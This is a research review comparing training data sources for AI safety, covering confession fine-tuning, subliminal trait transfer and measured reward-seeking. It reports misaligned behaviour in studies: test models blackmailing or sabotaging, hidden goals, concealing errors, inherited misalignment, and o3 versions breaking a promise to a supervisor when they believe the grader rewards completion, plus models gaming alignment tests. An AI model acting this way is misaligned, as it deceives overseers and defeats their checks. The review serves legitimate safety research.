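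Kutasov and colleagues call the ordinary filtered samples on-policy, but they count as self-generated because they form a fixed dataset. The answers written under an added instruction are also self-generated, although, as with refusal steering, they are less typical of the model. The rewritten advice is even less typical. These results show that a model can learn more from answers it wrote with help than from answers it wrote without help. They do not show that people or stronger models write better training answers, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the advice itself.

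The filter worked poorly because it checked only what the assistant did. In one answer sampled without an added instruction, Claude declined to sabotage a rival system but spent most of its reasoning on the rival's faults. In another, written with an added instruction, Claude reasoned that changing performance data would be falsification and planned to object through proper channels. A filter that checks only for sabotage would accept both. Here, training on answers further from the original model produced better behaviour, although the mathematical argument in *ThinkSafe* favours accepted answers that stay close to it. Kutasov and colleagues found similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 conversations, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

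The final rewrite had a surprisingly large effect. Without it, training on advice left the misalignment rate at 19%, close to the original 22%, even though Claude had written the answers under an instruction. An instruction had been enough for the dilemmas, perhaps because they closely resembled the tests and the model could copy the behaviour directly. Training on advice has to teach something more general. The advice and dilemma datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so removing only the rewrite gives better evidence about the effect of the answers.

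The model trained on advice also did better than models trained on the dilemmas on an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

On-policy training can also work. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards. They also found that filtering the ordinary samples with the preference model Anthropic used for reinforcement learning at the time worked even less well than filtering them with the simple judge. Neither the model's answers nor the preference model reflected a good standard for these situations. A developer can supply that standard through rewritten answers or a better grader.

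### Explaining the rules before showing examples

Some useful safety data contain no answers. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on generated documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, explain why documents can help. The same demonstrations can fit several principles, so a model may learn the wrong one. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that explained a taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, as a preference for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same taste as a preference for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations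 about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

Li and colleagues then trained models on documents explaining a model specification, a written account of how a model should behave, before ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. The combination reduced misalignment in tests like Anthropic's from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone on conversations with written reasoning, a method based on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. The advantage of the combination may shrink with more fine-tuning data, since fine-tuning with reasoning eventually did as well on Qwen3-32B, with both rates close to zero.

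In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to display chosen traits and then rewritten. Flash improved on all four safety tests, with gains from mild to significant, even though the tests used long conversations or software tools and the training data contained only single exchanges. Its general abilities changed little when the researchers mixed in ordinary training data. They advise developers with small budgets to save their strongest model for critiquing and rewriting answers. But they don't compare Pro's answers with answers that Flash wrote under the same instructions, so the benefit of using another model remains unclear.

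The same project shows how outside answers can teach unwanted habits. In one early dataset, the answers often asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Each example looked reasonable, but the trained model began asking for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers now search whole datasets for repeated patterns, because they miss them when they check examples one at a time. Synthetic data without tool use also sometimes made the model worse at using tools. In a safety test, a model that fails to use a tool could appear to be refusing a harmful action on principle.

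### Confessing to mistakes the model never made

The most direct evidence against using a model's own outputs comes from training models to admit mistakes. Self-report fine-tuning uses short conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, wrongly in half of the examples. The user then asks whether the answer was truthful, and the assistant either admits the answer was false or confirms it was true. Earlier work found that models trained this way also admitted to hidden goals that the training never mentioned.

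In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested whether the wrong answers should come from the model itself. They asked GPT-4.1 each question ten times from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and kept the questions it answered correctly between 40% and 80% of the time. The two training sets had the same questions and conversation format. One used wrong answers the model had given, and the other used "foreign" errors, which were wrong options it had never chosen in the ten attempts.

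Training on foreign errors transferred better to new situations. In one test, the model acted as a tutor while secretly trying to get the user's email address or send the user to a particular link. The model trained on foreign errors scored close to perfect on admitting this goal when asked directly, while the model trained on its own errors scored much lower. Another test gave the models right and wrong answers to defend, with an instruction to conceal any mistake. The model trained on foreign errors confessed 48 percentage points more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For the model trained on its own errors, the difference was only 5 points, no better than before training.

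However, training on foreign errors made the model much less reliable on facts. On new questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, the model trained on foreign errors was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own errors. The study gives the original model's error rate as essentially 0% in one place and 9% in another. If 9% is right, training on the model's own errors did almost no harm. Even if 0% is right, foreign errors did more than four times as much harm as the model's own.

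Half of the training conversations contained a false answer for the model to copy, and with foreign errors the model could usually have given a better answer. It was therefore learning to give false answers as well as to confess to them. Chaurasia and colleagues say that the method doesn't work without these false answers, and conclude that it suits auditing but not training a model for release. A developer could train a copy of the model to confess, question it about hidden goals, and then discard it.

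They tested two explanations for the better transfer:

- **The model may treat its own mistakes as correct.** A confession would then contradict what it had learned. If so, training should work better with wrong answers that the model gives only rarely. Chaurasia and colleagues compared errors that it gave 13% of the time on average with errors that it gave 65% of the time, on questions of similar difficulty. The two versions did almost equally well at admitting a hidden goal, and both did much worse than the version trained on foreign errors.
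- **The model may learn only to disown its own answers.** If so, it should reject its own errors but accept foreign ones. In fact, the models from both kinds of training rejected foreign errors 89% of the time. The model trained on its own errors was also more willing to reject its own wrong answers, at 47% compared with 27%.

Neither test can separate the effect of an answer's source from the effect of its near-zero probability. A foreign error is by definition one that the model never gives, and such errors may differ in kind from those it gives 13% of the time. The study also covers only GPT-4.1, largely with one random seed, and the researchers had no access to the model's internals. The result is a strong reason to test both kinds of error in honesty training, but a weak basis for predicting how models learn to refuse, because refusal training doesn't usually teach the model to write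 a bad answer first.

### When stored preference data do better

The quality of a model's current answers can also determine which preference data work better. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train models on either stored answers from the public UltraFeedback dataset or answers sampled from the model itself. The prompts were the same, and a preference model called PairRM chose the better answer in every pair. Choosing answers this way avoids a weakness of some comparisons in *More is Less*, which labelled answers as better or worse according to who wrote them.

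The table gives win rates on the helpfulness test AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length. Gains are in percentage points:

| Model | Starting win rate | Gain from stored answers | Gain from own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 12.7 | 5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on stored answers | 20.8% | 3.0 | 12.5 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 0.2 | −1.6 |

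Llama-3's own answers were three times as effective as stored ones, but Zephyr's were only 0.4 times as effective. After one round of training on stored answers, Zephyr's own answers became four times as effective. Zephyr reached 33.3% when trained on stored answers and then its own, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own answers.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned little about which answers people prefer, so it benefits most from a wide variety of examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already produce fairly good answers and benefits most from high-quality ones.

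They checked this by training Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback answers but less varied. At first, the Llama-3 answers raised Zephyr's win rate by only 5.4 points, about as much as its own answers did. After a round of training on stored answers, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 points from more stored answers and 12.5 points from Zephyr's own. Higher quality could therefore explain more than half of the advantage of Zephyr's own answers over stored answers at that stage. The remaining four points may come from training on answers that Zephyr was likely to write.

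The study also proposes a simple way to choose between the two sources before training:

1. For each prompt, take two answers from the model and two from the stored dataset.
2. Let the preference model compare each of the model's answers with each stored answer.
3. Train on whichever source wins more of these comparisons.

Llama-3's own answers won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. (The paper's formula for this score is reversed, but its conclusions fit only this reading.) The test correctly identified the better source for all three. It failed for a version of Zephyr already trained on its own answers. That version's answers won 58% of the comparisons, but it still improved more from stored data. The rule amounts to using the better answers, so it may be possible to explain the results without two distinct stages.

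These experiments measured helpfulness, and results for safety could differ. The models in *More is Less* had already been through supervised safety training, which may be why their own answers worked well. A model that has never learned to refuse may need outside examples first. Under the two-stage account, it would then switch to its own answers once they are better than the stored ones.

### Can a model learn something it never does?

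One general objection to on-policy training is that a model can't generate examples of behavior it isn't capable of. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that weak models rarely find the best answers by exploring.

A model needs outside data to learn new facts, because it can't discover the contents of an unfamiliar safety policy by sampling, however many answers a grader scores. In Anthropic's experiments, documents also taught facts about the constitution better than chats containing the same information. But knowledge alone isn't enough to make a model behave as described. Google DeepMind's early models could recall the traits described in their training documents before they reliably showed them in conversation.

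The objection is weaker for behaviour that a model already shows partially or under instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 could write good ethical advice with its constitution in view, and training taught it to do so without it. A grader can also reward partial success. In the beneficial-traits experiment of Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model rewarded for meeting detailed criteria scored 0.607 on new conversations testing the same traits, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. The baseline's score shows that ordinary answers already met some of the criteria, so reinforcement learning had partial successes to reward.

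### Can a model's own data pass on hidden flaws?

Another objection is that a model's outputs may carry flaws that no filter can find. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model an unusual trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

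Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which made it misbehave more broadly, then used it to produce reasoning for school mathematics problems. They discarded wrong answers and any reasoning that showed signs of misbehaviour. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on data from well-behaved teachers. A safety classifier that checks refusals one at a time would probably miss traits passed on in this way.

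In these experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same starting weights or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that helps to explain this. Suppose a teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small training step that changes its weights by Δ_T. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data, its own change Δ_S satisfies

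Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change and, except in a special case, moves partly in the same direction, even if the data are unrelated to what the teacher learned.

A model trained on the outputs of an unaltered frozen copy of itself starts with the same weights and flaws as the copy, so imitation can at most preserve those flaws. The risk of adding flaws is greater when the source differs from the student, for example because it is an earlier checkpoint with a problem that later training removed. An instruction can also create a difference, as when Cloud and colleagues gave teachers their animal preferences by prompting them. Refusal steering might therefore transmit side effects of its instruction, such as general caution, along with the refusals, though Cloud and colleagues did not test this.

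Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With one LoRA setting, a model trained to pick up a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty. The rate before training was 9%.

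Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, transferred preferences without LoRA, updating all the weights of small Pythia models instead. Preferences sometimes transferred between models with different starting weights, but the effect was usually much weaker. Among the students that showed a stronger preference than every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the target animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order.

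In Tang and colleagues' experiments, on-policy distillation also passed on preferences through the teacher's probabilities, even though the student wrote all the text. Removing the names of animals from the loss in one test greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model. Training on the student's own answers therefore doesn't protect it from a flawed teacher. An unrelated teacher would probably pass on fewer hidden traits, but it might have its own flaws and would bring an unfamiliar style.

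### Does a grader teach the model to please it?

Reinforcement learning adds a further risk, because a model may score best by working out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

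Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of generated documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and measured how much their behaviour differed.

They applied this to versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

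| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it trained on any documents, so the larger change came from documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. The late version could behave very honestly, but whether it did depended on what it had learned about the grader. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests of harmless programming style choices. It did not appear when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so the model had not simply become more obedient in general.

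This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it does not show that training on a model's own answers causes it. The study had no comparison model trained on written answers, and the rewards were for completing tasks, not for safe behaviour. On-policy distillation also uses the model's own answers but gives them no overall score, so the model has less obvious reason to guess what a grader will reward. Rejection sampling may encourage some guessing, because the model can learn the classifier's mistakes.

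Rewarding honesty directly might reduce the problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models this way, and those models cheated and deceived less. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests because it detects what they reward. Better scores therefore can't rule out reward-seeking. A stronger check would be to repeat the document experiment after safety training, comparing a model trained with a grader against one trained on written answers to the same prompts.
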